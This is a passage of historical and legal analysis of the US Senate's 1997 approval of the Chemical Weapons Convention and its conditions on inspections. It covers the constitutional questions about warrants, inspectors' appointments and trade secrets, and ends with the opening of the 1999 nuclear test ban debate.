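Opponents said the Convention would burden some 8,000 American companies, while a Senate supporter put the number at about 2,000. Some 1,800 of these would only have to tick a box showing the range of organic chemicals they made, and about 140 were likely to receive routine inspections. Many of the 140 belonged to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had advised on the rules and backed the treaty. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, argued that the association spoke for only 192 very large firms and that most others opposed the treaty, though he cited no survey.

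### The opponents' arguments

Jesse Helms, who had voted against the INF Treaty, now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. He told the Senate that the Convention "is not global, it is not verifiable, and it will not work". He also said that inspectors from China or Iran could go through a company's confidential papers, question its employees and take samples, whereas an American police officer would need a warrant. Supporters had warned that the treaty would take effect without the United States. Helms asked in reply since when Belgium, Luxembourg and Bangladesh had dictated American security policy.

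The Heritage Foundation made the fullest sovereigntist argument on the day the debate opened. Moore (1997), in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, wrote that earlier arms treaties had been matters between governments and had affected perhaps only the Americans who worked on weapons, while this one would "reach inside the United States". He expected inspectors to seize trade secrets without paying for them, which he thought the Fifth Amendment forbade, and he described the OPCW as a costly "U.N.-style bureaucracy" that served a globalist agenda. He also complained about paperwork, which the Commerce Department estimated would take a company between 2.9 and 9 hours for each chemical it handled. That is a minor burden for most firms, and the possible loss of a secret formula was a much more serious complaint.

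Eagle Forum, the conservative group that Phyllis Schlafly founded, was blunter, telling readers on 9 April that "UN busybodies" would be able to inspect any site on demand, "even individual homes", without a warrant (Eagle Forum, 1997). It listed the Convention alongside UN treaties on women and children, global taxes and international gun control, and called the vote a test of whether Republican senators would stand up to President Clinton.

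Hawks raised other objections, unrelated to foreigners' authority over Americans. Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea had not joined. Russia had signed but not ratified. It had declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, but newspapers reported that the Pentagon's intelligence agency thought it might have as much as 75,000. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemical weapons scientist, said his country had developed new nerve agents whose ingredients were not on the treaty's lists.

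Critics complained most persistently about Articles X and XI. Article X provides for members to help one another defend against chemical attack, and Article XI encourages trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Helms called the articles "poisons for peace". He feared that Iran would join, obtain Western protective suits and masks, and work out how to defeat them. Dick Cheney, Bush's former defence secretary, wrote that the articles would greatly speed up the spread of chemical weapons.

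Some of these objections were hard to reconcile. Eagle Forum wrote both that Iran would not sign the Convention and that the Convention obliged the United States to transfer chemical technology to Iran. Biden similarly noticed that senators who wanted to wait until the rogue states had joined were also arguing that the treaty would be worthless with those states in it. He concluded that they would oppose the treaty either way.

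### Could the treaty be both unverifiable and too intrusive?

Moore, Helms and Eagle Forum all argued that inspectors would be unable to catch cheats and would have too much power over Americans. These charges seem to conflict, because catching more cheats would also mean more inspection of American companies. In September 1996 the White House declassified part of a 1993 intelligence estimate, which the Congressional Record (1997) for 24 April reprinted. Analysts had concluded that a determined country could hide a small programme from challenge inspections by "using the delays and managed access rules allowed by the convention". Iran, for example, could hide a secret factory using the same rules that would protect American ones.

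Opponents could consistently argue that inspections would burden American companies and still miss cheats. The United States would declare its plants honestly and let the inspectors in, while a cheating government would leave its secret plant off the list and use every permitted delay if somebody asked to see it. Eagle Forum made this argument when it wrote that the United States feels bound by treaties while others do not. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who led the opposition with Helms, made it more carefully. Without Russia and the other countries that had chemical weapons, he said, the inspections would fall almost entirely on the United States, which would be paying a quarter of the costs "to verify our own compliance". Moore added that a cheat could use membership as cover, as Iraq had done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

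The opponents also had an alternative in Kyl's bill on chemical and biological weapons, which the Senate had passed on 17 April. It relied on American law alone, with no role for foreign inspectors. Moore recommended voting for it as protection against the charge of being "in favor of poison gas".

This defence works as an argument against having a treaty at all, but it is a weak reason to amend one, and Helms was offering to support the Convention if the Senate amended it. One of his conditions would have kept the United States out until the president could certify high confidence in detecting a single tonne of illegal chemical agent within a year. Paul Wellstone, a Minnesota Democrat, called this an unachievable standard. Even approaching it would have required giving inspectors far more access to chemical plants everywhere, including American ones, yet Helms was also demanding that inspectors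 get warrants.

Supporters accepted that verification would be imperfect but argued that the United States would know more with the treaty than without it. The White House conceded that inspectors would struggle to tell a weapons programme from legitimate business, but argued that declarations and inspections would make cheating riskier and more expensive, and that the bigger a secret programme grew, the more likely it was to be found. James Woolsey, Clinton's first CIA director, had testified in 1994 that American intelligence agencies had to look for chemical weapons in any case, and that the Convention gave them another tool. Edward Rowny, an arms adviser to Reagan and Bush, pointed out that American inspectors would have a chance to catch violators only if the United States joined.

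This is a good answer where the danger is a stockpile large enough to matter in a war, but it is much weaker for small groups. In the same papers, the White House admitted that the Convention would not have stopped Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, because the cult had bought its chemicals inside Japan. The Senate later wrote this admission into its resolution. Honest countries also still bear a burden under the Convention, and the argument is only that the extra information is worth it. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, eventually accepted this, judging the United States "marginally better off" inside the Convention.

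### Getting the treaty to a vote

The Convention was largely the work of Republican presidents. Vice President Bush presented a draft on Reagan's behalf in 1984, and his own administration signed the finished text a week before he left office. Clinton sent it to the Senate in November 1993, but the Senate did not vote on it in 1994, even though Democrats controlled the chamber. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it 13 to 5 in April 1996, and the Senate scheduled a vote for that September. On the day debate was due to begin, Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked Lott to cancel the vote. Lott believed the treaty would have lost, and said later that he would have voted against it.

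Two things had changed by the following spring. First, enough other countries had ratified the Convention for it to take effect on 29 April 1997, whatever the Senate did. If the United States stayed out, it would have no seat on the OPCW's executive council for at least a year and no Americans among the inspectors. American companies would immediately need extra paperwork to export certain chemicals, and after three years some of that trade would be banned. Supporters estimated that the industry could lose up to $600 million a year in sales. Biden, whose state of Delaware depended heavily on chemicals, pointed out that the Bush administration had pushed for these penalties to punish countries that refused to join, and nobody had expected the United States to be one of them.

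The administration had also begun to bargain. In January 1997 Lott wrote to Clinton that bipartisanship had to be "a two-way street". He wanted the president to ask for the Senate's consent to changes in two older arms treaties, which the administration had said it could make without a two-thirds vote:

- a line between permitted defences against short-range missiles and the defences that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted
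- the addition of other former Soviet republics to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty
- new limits on forces at the edges of the area covered by the treaty on conventional forces in Europe

This was a sovereigntist complaint in that it concerned who may bind the country. Clinton agreed to submit the first and third but refused to submit the second.

In March Lott wrote again, warning that Helms was unlikely to consider the Convention until the administration produced a plan to reorganise the foreign affairs agencies. Helms had wanted this for years, and Clinton had vetoed a bill that would have closed only one agency. Now Clinton agreed to abolish two, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the United States Information Agency, and to move many of the foreign aid agency's functions into the State Department. Lott denied that there was a quid pro quo, but he called the subjects "parallel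 issues" and listed the concessions in the speech announcing his vote. Moore assumed that there had been a trade, and wrote that State Department reorganisation was "too cheap an exchange" for such a flawed treaty. Despite Lott's denial, the reorganisation was a concession to win support for the Convention, and it did not change how inspectors would work or what the Convention banned.

### The 28 agreed conditions

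Helms also had a list of changes he wanted to the terms on which the United States would join. The Senate debated his draft of the resolution, which had 33 conditions. Biden spent many hours in Helms's office negotiating over them, and the two men and the administration agreed on 28. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a volume of its hearings, prints 23 of these with short explanations. Seventeen of the 23 carry a number from Helms's list, and another replaced one of his proposals.

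Some conditions required no concession from the administration. One stated that nothing in the Convention required any action that the Constitution prohibited. The explanatory note pointed out that no treaty takes precedence over the Constitution anyway. Another asserted the Senate's right to attach reservations, which the Convention forbids, but the Senate attached none.

The conditions about authority inside the United States had more effect:

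- **Entry.** If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, the government must first get a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause and a description of what the search is for. For a routine inspection it needs an administrative warrant from a magistrate judge.
- **Money.** The United States would pay no more than $25 million a year in regular dues, adjusted for inflation, and nothing without an act of Congress. If the OPCW did not set up an independent office to audit itself, the United States would withhold half its dues after the first year.
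- **Changes to the treaty.** The president must send every amendment to the Senate for its consent. An American must attend every amendment conference and vote for or against. A single no vote can block an amendment, so the country could not find itself bound by a change because its delegate had stayed away.
- **Intelligence.** American agencies could not give the OPCW information until the president certified that there were procedures to protect its sources.
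- **Help for companies.** The Senate said that the On-Site Inspection Agency, which had escorted Soviet inspectors under the INF Treaty, should be able to help private firms prepare, if the owner agreed.

Together these conditions came close to meeting Rabkin's requirement that a government keep the final say over its own obligations. The OPCW could ask to enter a building, but an American judge would decide if the owner objected. The warrant condition also created a risk that the United States would be unable to admit inspectors it had promised to admit, because a foreign government's suspicion might not amount to probable cause. Congress and the courts had to deal with that problem later, beginning with the 1998 law implementing the treaty.

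The Convention limits the use of tear gas in war. In one of its last concessions, the administration let American forces use it to rescue downed pilots. Helms said the treaty would never have reached the floor otherwise.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, compared the fight over the convention with the one over the League of Nations. He said Wilson could have brought the United States into the League if he had made modest concessions to Lodge. Clinton had accepted 28 of 33 conditions, and Moynihan appealed to Republicans who saw themselves as Lodge's successors to accept those terms.

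### The five conditions the Senate removed

Biden moved to strike the five remaining conditions one at a time, and each vote needed only a simple majority.

| Condition | What it required | Why supporters opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Russia must ratify first, make progress on an earlier agreement to destroy its chemical weapons and give up its weapons programme | It let hardliners in the Russian parliament decide American policy |
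| 30 | China, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran, Iraq and other suspected states must ratify first | It let the worst governments decide when, or if, the United States joined |
| 31 | The president must bar inspectors from states such as Iran, Cuba and China | Other countries would bar American inspectors in return |
| 32 | Members must delete Article X and amend Article XI first | Any one member could veto the change |
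| 33 | The president must certify high confidence in detecting one tonne of illegal agent within a year | No inspection system could meet the standard |

The Senate voted 71 to 29 to remove condition 30, and then removed the other four. The treaty's supporters called four of the five "killer" conditions because they would have kept the United States out until others acted or an impossible requirement was met.

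Unlike the other four conditions, Condition 31 would not have delayed American membership. It was also the only one directly about foreigners on American soil, and Lott had hoped to save it. Wellstone argued that the United States could already reject individual inspectors every year, and that it might sometimes help to let a Chinese inspector see that the Americans were not cheating. Condition 31 was aimed at inspectors from hostile countries, so hawks had as much reason to want it as sovereigntists, and a sovereigntist with no particular fear of China would have objected equally to an inspector from an ally such as Belgium.

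### Who changed their minds?

On the morning of the final vote, Clinton sent Lott a letter about Articles X and XI. He named three ways members might abuse the articles, including transfers that helped chemical weapons to spread. He wrote that he would regard such abuse as a threat to the country's supreme interests and would "be prepared to withdraw from the treaty". Lott told the Senate that Clinton had promised to withdraw, but Clinton had said only that he would be prepared to, and the Convention already allowed any member to leave for such reasons. Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican, said you could argue both sides from the letter alone, and Christopher Bond of Missouri called it a placebo. But the letter gave Lott something new to show colleagues on the objection that troubled them most.

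The treaty also had the support of prominent military leaders. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, backed it on behalf of all the service chiefs. Colin Powell and Norman Schwarzkopf, the best-known commanders of the Gulf War, supported it too. Helms countered with four former defence secretaries, Cheney, Caspar Weinberger, James Schlesinger and Donald Rumsfeld. Inhofe read out an exchange in which Schwarzkopf said that the United States should "absolutely not" share advanced chemical defences with Iran and admitted that he was not familiar with all the details of the treaty.

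The day before the vote, Bob Dole, the former Republican leader who had lost the 1996 presidential election to Clinton, announced his support. According to Biden, Dole had concluded that the new conditions did enough to fix the treaty's defects. Biden had also heard that Dole had run into Rowny at the Watergate Hotel.

All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for the treaty, which passed with seven votes to spare. Roll calls in the Congressional Record show that Lott, Michael Enzi, Mitch McConnell, Frank Murkowski and Craig Thomas voted for the tougher terms in condition 30, then accepted the treaty without them. Had those five voted no, the treaty would still have received 69 votes, two more than it needed. Lott's support probably counted for more than one vote, because he controlled the schedule and had spent weeks negotiating on behalf of undecided Republicans. Moore had counted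 10 or 12 of them and rated the treaty's chances at no better than even. Biden credited two other Republicans, Richard Lugar and John McCain, and said the treaty would have failed without them.

Two senators, Bond and Don Nickles of Oklahoma, voted to remove condition 30 but then voted against the treaty. Bond said he could not support it after the Senate had removed the protections he considered critical. Kyl gave the same reason. Helms had said he too could vote for the Convention with all 33 conditions attached. The offer committed him to little, because with those conditions the United States would probably never have joined. As far as Biden knew, Helms had not voted for an arms control treaty in 24 years.

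Senators' speeches on the last day suggest that the sovereignty objections had lost much of their force. Burns said that American sovereignty was in jeopardy, but spent most of his speech on Iran and Article XI. Sam Brownback of Kansas and John Ashcroft of Missouri based their opposition on the sharing of chemical technology. Strom Thurmond, by now a Republican, worried about verification and the states outside the treaty. Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas, however, still thought that inspections would violate the constitutional right against unreasonable searches, although the resolution required warrants. Orrin Hatch of Utah, who had found this his hardest arms control decision, called the warrant requirement "extremely important" and voted yes.

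After the vote, Helms said the administration had conceded the warrants and the tear gas rule only in the last days before he let the treaty go to the floor. The committee's list of 23 agreed conditions supports his account because it includes neither concession.

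## Can international inspectors lawfully enter private property in the United States?

International inspectors can enter private property if the owner consents or an American judge issues a warrant. Congress set those terms in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, eighteen months after the Senate approved the treaty. The law was necessary because the Convention binds governments, and American courts would not enforce its obligations against a company until Congress acted.

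The legal question is older than the Convention. Louis Henkin, a scholar of foreign affairs law, published *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law* in 1958. In 1988, the year the INF inspections began, David Koplow wrote a law review article on the constitutional limits to verifying treaties inside the United States. John Yoo, then a law professor at Berkeley, credits Henkin in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998) with identifying many of the problems long before the chemical weapons debate. Yoo also quotes Henkin's observation that the Supreme Court had never held a treaty provision unconstitutional, which was still true in the 1990s, and suspects that the justices sometimes stretched the law to avoid doing so.

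In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a treaty can override the Bill of Rights. The case concerned the military trials of civilian women who had killed their servicemen husbands. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign country could free Congress or the president from the Constitution's restraints. Fear that treaties could do so had driven much of the campaign for the Bricker Amendment. By the 1990s, lawyers were arguing about what the Constitution required of international inspectors.

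### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only for probable cause. Robert Bork, a former federal appeals judge, thought the Chemical Weapons Convention would bypass these protections. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Citizens' Letter on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) quoted him to senators just before they voted on the treaty. He wrote that a foreign state could demand an inspection without probable cause, and that the US government would have to enforce it even if the owner objected. He added that employees would have to answer questions and open their files, and that "no one will be shown a search warrant".

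The Justice Department had already answered most of this in *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), its testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The testimony predicted that most owners would consent to inspections, since the chemical industry backed the treaty. If an owner refused a routine inspection, officials would ask a judge for an administrative warrant, except in an emergency. To issue one, a judge must find that the inspectors chose the site under reasonable, neutral rules, but does not need evidence that the owner broke the law. The Supreme Court had approved this lower standard in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections. The opponents' letter to senators cited the same case against the treaty. Both sides had read it correctly, because the Court required a warrant but allowed judges to issue it under the lower standard.

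They also disagreed about how much privacy a chemical company can expect. The Court allows officials to inspect some "closely regulated" industries without a warrant, and the Justice Department pointed out that several environmental laws already covered most of the plants in question. Bork replied that most of the 3,000 to 8,000 companies he expected the treaty to reach were not so heavily regulated. (The same question would arise over data centres.) Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the exception itself, telling the subcommittee that it lets the government escape the Fourth Amendment by intruding often enough. Bork was probably right about the companies, since the Convention covers ordinary manufacturers as well as large chemical firms, but his point mattered much less once the government had promised to seek warrants.

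Ronald Rotunda, a law professor at the University of Illinois, argued that the Convention's inspections had the same flaw as a drug-testing law the Supreme Court had struck down in 1997. That Georgia law required candidates for state office to pass a drug test. The Court rejected it by eight votes to one, partly because candidates could choose their test date and stay clean until then, so the tests would catch few drug users. Rotunda objected that the Convention let inspectors check trucks leaving a factory but not personal cars, any of which could carry a few drops of nerve agent. A court might well have cared about such gaps. But Georgia tested people without a warrant, and the Convention's inspectors could still compare a plant's equipment and records with what it had declared.

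Two supporters of the Convention, Barry Kellman and Edward Tanzman, made its critics' case easier with a 1994 paper. They proposed that Congress forbid courts to halt an inspection and let owners claim damages afterwards if the search turned out to be unconstitutional. Pilon asked whether the government could also restrict speech or religion if it paid compensation. Congress did not follow the proposal, and the Senate's 1997 condition required a warrant whenever an owner refused an inspection. Moore acknowledged this but still listed the Fourth Amendment among the rights the treaty would undermine.

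### What happens when an owner refuses

Suppose the OPCW wants to make a routine inspection of a plant that makes phosgene for the plastics industry. Phosgene is on the Convention's third schedule, so the OPCW picks the plant at random, using software that weighs where plants are and what it already knows about them. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, which contains the 1998 Act's inspection rules, a refusal would go like this:

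1. The OPCW notifies the State Department. Within six hours, or as soon as possible after that, the department gives the owner and the plant's operator a written notice. It states the type of inspection, why the OPCW chose the plant, the date and the inspectors' names.
2. The government asks for the owner's consent. The owner says no, and does not have to give a reason.
3. The Commerce Department applies to a federal judge for an administrative warrant. The owner's lawyers normally take no part in the hearing.
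4. The department submits a sworn statement that the Convention is in force, that the plant has to report what it makes, and that the OPCW chose it at random. The statement lists the areas and documents to be searched. It must also show that the visit will not take the year's total for plants of this kind above 20.
5. If the statement is complete, the judge has to issue the warrant promptly.
6. The inspectors arrive with an FBI agent and show their credentials. They may examine anything on the premises that bears on compliance, but generally not finances, prices, research, patents or personnel files. The owner decides who takes any samples, and no sample may go to a laboratory abroad.
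7. If the owner still blocks the gate, that is a violation of federal law, and the government can sue in a federal district court.

An owner may therefore freely refuse an inspection until a judge issues a warrant. Congress also tried to protect owners from pressure to consent. The government may not require anyone to give up a constitutional right in connection with the treaty to get a federal contract or benefit, so the Pentagon could not make its suppliers consent to inspections in advance.

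A challenge inspection would be much harder to force on an unwilling owner. The U.S. Code keeps the Senate's requirement of a criminal warrant, and to show probable cause the government has to give the judge the evidence or reasons that the requesting country supplied. A country whose suspicion rested on a secret source might not want to supply much. The Justice Department had planned to use administrative warrants for challenge inspections of declared plants and thought a criminal warrant might be necessary only at undeclared sites, but Congress required one for both.

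In 1996 the department accepted that a judge might sometimes refuse the request. It argued that the United States would still be complying with the Convention, which allows a government to consider its constitutional duties on searches and property when it grants access. Yoo thought it "by no means clear" how this would work, and noted that the Convention also forbids governments to use their constitutions to hide violations. The department's reading is reasonable when the refusal is honest. But a foreign government that suspected a hidden weapons plant would see only that an American judge had kept the inspectors out.

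### Who appointed the inspectors?

The Fourth Amendment protects a factory owner from American and foreign officials alike, but Yoo's own objection applied only to international inspectors. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president appoints senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the president, the courts or heads of departments appoint junior ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court ruled that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law must be appointed in one of these ways. OPCW inspectors would choose American sites, enter them, question staff and take samples, and federal law would punish anyone who obstructed them. No American official could dismiss them, and Yoo argued that voters would have nobody to hold responsible if they abused their power. His argument is a more exact version of Bolton's complaint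 about unelected global bodies.

Justice Department lawyers replied that the clause covers only people who already work for the federal government. Yoo pointed to *Buckley*, in which leaders of Congress had appointed most of the members of an election commission. If the department were right, he argued, Congress could have avoided the problem by giving the commission's powers to a private campaign group. This is a strong reply, but his own view has some trouble accounting for state officials, who have helped enforce federal law since the early years of the republic without federal appointments. He points out that state voters can remove these officials and that their powers come from their states, neither of which is true of an inspector from The Hague.

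Yoo thought Congress could fix the problem by relying on the owner's consent, so that the inspectors' authority came from an agreement and not from federal law, or by keeping whatever they found out of American criminal trials. In his Senate testimony he had also suggested having a federal judicial officer approve searches. Pilon, who agreed with nearly all of Yoo's analysis, thought there was "no way out of this dilemma". If the United States required approval from American judges, other countries could require it from their own, and the inspections would be worth little to the United States.

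The 1998 Act requires either consent or a judge's warrant for an inspection, and it gives American officials more control over the inspectors. An FBI agent goes on nearly every visit. The president can reject an individual inspector, and no court can review that decision. These rules give American voters someone to hold accountable, but the FBI's presence also ties the visits more closely to criminal investigation, which Yoo had wanted to keep separate. The OPCW still chooses the sites. No court seems to have ruled on Yoo's argument, so opponents of the next treaty with international inspectors can still use it.

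Congress also barred employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace safety regulator from joining the inspection teams, presumably to keep them from using an arms control visit to look for other violations.

### Trade secrets

An inspector who walks through a factory may learn how a company makes its products. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property. Bork warned that nobody could punish a foreign inspector for stealing a trade secret. Yoo added that the inspectors' legal immunity would leave the company with nobody to sue.

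Another part of the U.S. Code lets a company sue the federal government for damages if an OPCW inspector takes or reveals its information without permission. The government may not plead sovereign immunity, the rule that normally shields it from lawsuits. The company must first give a year's notice, during which American diplomats try to obtain redress. It must then produce enough evidence to suggest that the violation occurred, after which the government has to disprove the claim.

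The United States can try to recover the money abroad, including by suing an inspector's home country if he acted on its orders. An inspector whose conduct led to a judgment against the United States loses access to American banks and controlled exports for at least ten years. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged a leak faces at least five years of sanctions, though the president may waive them.

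The Constitution lets the government take private property if it pays for it, although payment cannot make a disclosed formula secret again. Even Rotunda accepted that the Takings Clause is the one guarantee in the Bill of Rights that money can satisfy. Congress answered the objection about trade secrets more completely than any other.

### The states and *Bond v. United States*

The last objection was about the states. In *Missouri v. Holland*, Missouri officials tried to stop the federal government from enforcing a law that protected migratory birds under a treaty. They argued that the law intruded on powers the Tenth Amendment reserved to the states, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) explains. Lower courts had accepted a similar argument before there was a treaty. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's central answer, quoted in the New York Times, was that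 if the treaty was valid, so was the law carrying it out. The ruling survived the Bricker campaign.

The 1998 Act brought the issue back to the Supreme Court in the case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. After discovering that her husband was the father of her closest friend's child, Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical online. Between November 2006 and June 2007 she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob, hoping to cause a rash. The friend noticed the powder almost every time and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. The local police took no action, but postal inspectors caught Bond on camera. Federal prosecutors charged her with mail theft and, under the Act, with using a chemical weapon.

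Bond argued that Congress had no power to punish a local assault. The appeals court found that the government had earlier given up defending the law as a regulation of trade between states, so the government had to rely on the treaty. Writing for the Supreme Court in *Bond v. United States*, Chief Justice John Roberts avoided the constitutional question. He held that courts should not read a federal law as reaching "purely local crimes" unless Congress clearly says so, and that no ordinary speaker of English would describe what Bond did as using a chemical weapon. Her chemical weapons conviction therefore could not stand.

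In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court did not decide whether a valid treaty lets Congress pass laws that the Constitution would otherwise leave to the states, so *Missouri v. Holland*, which held that it does, is still the law. According to *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, only Justices Thomas, Scalia and Alito would have recognised limits on the treaty power that courts could enforce, and only Scalia and Thomas would have narrowed Congress's power to pass laws that carry treaties out. The undecided question matters less for inspections of chemical plants, because chemical companies sell across state lines and Congress could probably regulate their plants under its commerce power without any treaty. A treaty that reached into what people do at home would depend much more heavily on *Holland*.

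### Inspections the president can refuse

The 1998 Act also lets the president refuse a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection might threaten national security. This power goes much further than the warrant rules. The Convention makes some allowance for a government's constitutional duties, but it gives no general right to refuse a challenge inspection on security grounds.

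Congress took a similar approach to nuclear inspections in 2006, when it passed a law to implement the U.S. Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Additional protocols give the agency wider access than its ordinary inspections do. According to the U.S. Code, the United States had no duty to accept one because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. It joined to show its commitment to the nonproliferation system and to open its civil nuclear industry to the same inspections that countries without nuclear weapons accept.

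The American protocol contains a national security exclusion, which lets the United States keep inspectors away from places, activities and information of "direct national security significance". The law extends the exclusion to environmental sampling, so the IAEA cannot sample over a wide area of the country if doing so would give it access to anything the exclusion covers. The rules on notice and credentials for visits resemble those for chemical plants, and the law again provides for warrants. It also bars inspectors who are nationals of countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, which did not include China. This was a narrower version of condition 31, which the Senate had struck out in 1997.

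The nuclear exclusion does little harm to verification, because the IAEA's main task is to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them, and the United States is known to have them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, binds the United States to the same ban as every other member. The president's power to refuse inspections could cover a site that another government suspects of violating that ban.

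### Practice, and the fear of copies

President Clinton did not authorise the Commerce Department to obtain warrants until June 1999, more than two years after the Convention took effect. Since then OPCW inspectors have visited American chemical plants, and they also monitored the destruction of the American stockpile, which ended in 2023. The escorts were a burden on the FBI. In 1999 Congress arranged for the FBI to recover up to $2 million of its costs over two years, and in 2000 Congress dropped the FBI escort at the plants destroying the weapons. The Act requires the president to report the number of inspections to Congress every year. There seems to be no published court decision about a contested warrant, which fits the Justice Department's prediction that owners would usually consent.

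No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, in the United States or anywhere else, so nobody has tested the criminal warrant rule or the president's power to refuse. The American rules do not explain the lack of requests, since governments have not requested inspections of countries without such rules either.

Some supporters of the Convention complain that the American exemptions weakened it for everyone, because other members could write the same terms into their own laws. Pilon, who opposed the Convention, had made much the same point. The complaint is fairly weak for routine inspection warrants, because a judge must issue one when the paperwork is in order. The ban on sending samples abroad does more harm. Inspectors can bring their own testing equipment, but a foreign laboratory is a check that the inspected government does not control, and a cheating government would be glad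 to remove it. The president's power to refuse an inspection is the most damaging exemption. Iran could copy it, and the United States would be in a poor position to object.

The Convention's own delays and managed access rules already help a government hide a weapons plant, even without an American example to follow. The American exemptions mostly make it easier for such a government to refuse inspections openly and claim that it is only doing what the United States does. The warrant rules helped win votes in 1997, but the power to refuse inspections wasn't needed for that, because Congress passed it in 1998, after the Senate had consented to the treaty.

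## Why did the nuclear test ban treaty fail two years later?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) failed mainly because most Republican senators thought the United States might one day need to test its nuclear weapons again, and doubted that anyone could catch a country testing in secret. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, leaving it 19 short of the 67 votes it needed. Foreign inspectors, who had taken up much of the debate over chemical weapons, hardly came up.

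### What the treaty requires

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, including the underground tests that the 1963 agreement left out. President Clinton signed it in September 1996, two weeks after the UN General Assembly endorsed it by 158 votes to 3. The main nuclear powers understand the ban as "zero-yield", meaning that a test may not start even a small self-sustaining chain reaction. Governments may still run subcritical experiments, which put nuclear material under pressure without starting such a reaction.

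The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations worldwide. About half, 170, record seismic waves, which is close to the number Penney had proposed in 1958. The others record sound in the air and sea or sample the air for radioactive particles. If the readings look suspicious, a member can ask for an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 governments on the treaty's Executive Council must vote for it. Inspectors may then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres under managed access rules.

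Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Under the test ban treaty, a country would need 29 other votes to start one. Sovereigntists should have preferred the test ban's rule because it made it harder for a rival to send inspectors to the American test site in Nevada, but hawks had reason to dislike it because it also made it harder for the United States to send a team to Russia or China.

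The treaty cannot take effect until the United States and 43 other named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors, have ratified it.

### Twelve days in October

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms would not consider it until the administration had submitted two unrelated agreements, the changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators wrote to him asking for hearings, and in September Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, threatened to hold up Senate business until the treaty got a vote. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, Trent Lott then called for a quick vote because he was confident that the Republicans could defeat it. *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower, 2008), which compares the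 two treaty fights, credits this to Jon Kyl, who had been organising opponents since the spring without the Democrats noticing.

Lott first proposed holding the vote on 7 October. The Democrats objected, but on 1 October they accepted a vote on the 12th after 14 hours of debate, with one amendment for each party. They had demanded a vote for two years and could hardly refuse one. The Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, complained in the Congressional Record for 13 October that the Foreign Relations Committee had held 23 days of hearings on the INF Treaty and 14 on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but only one on the test ban. Helms replied that three committees had held seven hearings between them, and that the Senate had debated the chemical treaty for only 18 hours. James Inhofe made the better argument that the schedule had needed unanimous consent, so any Democrat could have blocked it.

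Within days the Democrats knew they would lose. Lott was willing to postpone the vote if Clinton requested a delay and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton asked for the delay in writing on 11 October but would not make the promise. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican who supported the treaty, told the Senate that Clinton had said at a White House dinner that he would have a hard time explaining such a promise to allies (Congressional Record, 8 October). On 12 October Daschle offered to wait until 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances", by which he mainly meant new nuclear tests in South Asia. Lott tentatively agreed, but all 100 senators had to consent to the change. Helms, Inhofe, Kyl and Bob Smith of New Hampshire were among those who refused.

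Sixty-two senators had signed a letter saying they preferred a delay, and a simple majority could still have kept the treaty off the floor by voting down Lott's motion to return to it. All 45 Democrats voted against the motion and the other 55 senators voted for it, including the four Republicans who went on to support the treaty. At least 17 of the 62 signers therefore voted to go ahead after asking for a delay, which is the clearest evidence of party discipline in the episode.

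### The arsenal and the cheats

Six former defence secretaries, four of whom had also opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention, wrote to Lott that confidence in the nuclear stockpile would inevitably decline without testing. Kyl made this argument most fully when he opened the debate (Congressional Record, 8 October). He said that American engineers had designed warheads to last about 20 years and had then replaced them with new designs, which they had to test. Warheads contain radioactive materials that decay and can damage the parts around them, he said, and about a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests to solve problems that appeared after deployment. He also said that only one of the nine weapon types in the stockpile had all six available safety features, and that adding the missing ones would often require a test.

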